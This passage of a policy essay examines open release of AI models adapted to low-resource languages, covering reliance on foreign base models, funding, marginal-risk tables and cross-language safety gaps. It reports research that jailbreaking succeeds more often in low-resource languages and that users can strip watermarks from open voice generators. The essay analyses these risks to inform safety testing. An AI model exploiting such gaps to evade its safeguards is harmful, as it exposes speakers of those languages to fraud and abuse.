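Most local models begin with weights from American or Chinese companies. Orange started from Alibaba's Qwen, AI Singapore from Nvidia's Nemotron 3, and Bodhan AI from another Nvidia model for its speech recognizer. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counts 257 AI models on sale worldwide, two of them built in India, and reports that India uses American and Chinese models for almost all of its AI work.

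A team that starts from foreign weights leaves the original developer to choose the pretraining data, the design, the license, and whether and when to publish the next version. These choices can have large effects on small languages. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. Its researchers concluded that more training data can't fully make up for this. Replacing the vocabulary would have meant changing parts of the trained model, so they left it for later.

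Developers also use closed services to build open models. Orange translated most of its Wolof instructions with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 of the translated sentences 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 324 million tokens into African languages. If Google or OpenAI changed its prices or terms, the finished models would still work, but making new ones the same way could cost more or violate the terms.

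The chips come from abroad too, since every training run described here used Nvidia processors.

The local team still has substantial control. It can keep the copy it already has, and it can change suppliers, as AI Singapore did when it moved from Google's and Meta's models to Nvidia's. Yu and colleagues applied the same method to three model families and found that the best multilingual model before adaptation was not always the best afterward. A team that keeps its own text, instructions and tests can therefore start again from whichever base model is best at the time. These data may stay useful longer than the adapted weights.

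Switching can bring large gains. After adaptation, the larger Nemotron model's score on AI Singapore's set of Southeast Asian tests rose from 49.3 to 63.4, and the smaller one's rose from 46.1 to 51.6. India's experience with Sarvam suggests that a country that pays for its own model instead may have to accept weaker results for a while.

Someone has to pay for the upkeep, which includes adapting each new base model, repeating the tests and fixing errors that users report. AI Singapore has government funding, and Orange can treat the work as a business expense. AI4Bharat has relied on grants from Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology program, and from Nilekani Philanthropies and the EkStep Foundation. It also gets research grants and computing credits from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, which are among the companies its work might make India less dependent on.

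Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million in private investment that went to Indian-language AI startups in 2026, leaving $54 million for all the others (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). Investors expect a return, and maintaining a free model for 1.5 million Bodo speakers is unlikely to provide one. A grant-funded open model remains available after the grant ends, but it slowly goes out of date.

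Open release reduces dependence on any one supplier much more than dependence on foreign technology as a whole. It protects users well against a sudden price rise or a discontinued product, but gives them little protection if American and Chinese developers all stop publishing good models.

### How much risk a small tool or a large generator adds

Narrow models pose few of the risks that worry critics of open release. The worst plausible use of a transliteration model is probably matching a person's name across records in different scripts, which AI4Bharat describes as a benefit for land records. Keyboards and closed language models can already do this, so publishing a slightly better tool adds very little risk.

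The table applies Kapoor and colleagues' six steps for judging marginal risk to a speech recognizer and to a large multilingual text generator.

| Step | Speech recognizer for a low-resource language | Large multilingual generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | A government or company transcribes calls in bulk and searches them | Fraud and propaganda in more languages and, with the most capable models, cyberattacks |
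| Existing risk | People can listen to calls, and Meta's speech models are already public | Closed models and older open ones already write in many of these languages |
| Existing defenses | Encrypted calls, privacy law | Spam filters and human moderators, which tend to be weaker outside the main languages |
| Evidence of added risk | Error rates on ordinary conversation are still high, which limits the gain | Strongest for cyberattacks, and mostly from tests |
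| Ease of defense | Easy for people who use encrypted apps, hard for ordinary phone calls | Hard until filters work well in the language |
| Assumptions | Accuracy on conversation improves slowly | Open models stay only months behind closed ones |

The case for openly releasing a speech recognizer depends on what already exists for the language. Another Wolof recognizer adds little surveillance risk because MMS, Omnilingual ASR and DONDO are already public. The first usable recognizer for a language adds more, because until then anyone who wanted to monitor its speakers had to employ people who understood them. So the languages that benefit most from open release can also be the ones where it adds the most risk. The benefit is probably still larger in most cases, but speakers who have reason to fear their government may disagree.

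Speech generators need separate judgment because people can use them to imitate someone's voice. A company that runs a closed service can add a hidden marker to the audio it produces. Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open model can leave out or remove such markers, so platforms and listeners are less likely to recognize a fake. People may also be less alert to fakes in a language that voice-cloning software has never covered. A team publishing a speech generator should therefore test whether it can copy a voice from a short recording, and consider withholding that feature.

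Publishing a large generative model and publishing a version adapted to another language are separate decisions with different risks. Abilities such as finding software flaws come from the base model, and once it is published, anyone can use them in English. The AfriqueLLM results suggest that adaptation mostly adds fluency, so the main added risk of publishing the adapted version is convincing fraud, harassment or propaganda in that language. If the base model was too dangerous to publish, withholding a Wolof version does little to reduce that danger.

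### Safety gaps between languages

Safety training and moderation software often work less well outside the main languages. In 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now long out of date, were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The small Basque chat model that Sainz and colleagues adapted in 2025 also gave unsafe answers more often in Basque than in English, although the test was tiny.

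Newer results from India are mixed. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, tested five open-weight models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five refused every harmful prompt in Indian languages, but their safety scores on tasks connected with digital public services ranged from 20% to 100%. The round figures suggest that the tests were short, so small differences between models mean little. Still, refusing an openly dangerous request is clearly easier than handling a delicate question about a government service, and a developer who tests only refusals would miss failures of the second kind.

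Moderation software has to recognize a message's language and then judge its content. General models are worse at both kinds of task in African languages, according to results that Azime and colleagues compiled for Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The best model identified a sentence's language correctly 80% of the time for African languages and 98% for western, northern and southern European ones. The best scores for sorting sentences by topic were 75% and 88%. These are not tests of moderation, but a filter built on such a model would probably miss more harmful messages in Hausa than in German, and block more harmless ones.

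Closed models, like open ones, can have weaker safeguards outside English. If a closed model's safeguards already work poorly in a language, releasing an open model adds less risk there than it would in English, even though speakers of that language face more risk overall. The added risk would grow if closed providers fixed their safeguards, which they can do for all their users at once.

Adapting a model can also change its safety in ways the developers don't measure. On four English tests of safety and bias, Orange's 14-billion-parameter model improved from 54 to 73 out of 100, while the smallest fell from 30 to 22. The extra training meant to reinforce good behavior used 233,804 pairs of better and worse answers, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. Lecorvé and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test safety in Wolof, including for phishing and culturally inappropriate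 answers.

Researchers have begun to build the tests that such teams need. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers safety and refusal in African languages and cites two other benchmarks from the same year, UbuntuGuard and TukaBench. Azime and colleagues rank languages by their readiness for this work, using the amount of text, test scores, number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. The ranking helps identify where a first benchmark is feasible, but it favors languages that are already better served. Speakers of Serer or Diola would wait longest for safety tests if benchmarks were built in that order, so a team adapting a model to either language has to write its own.
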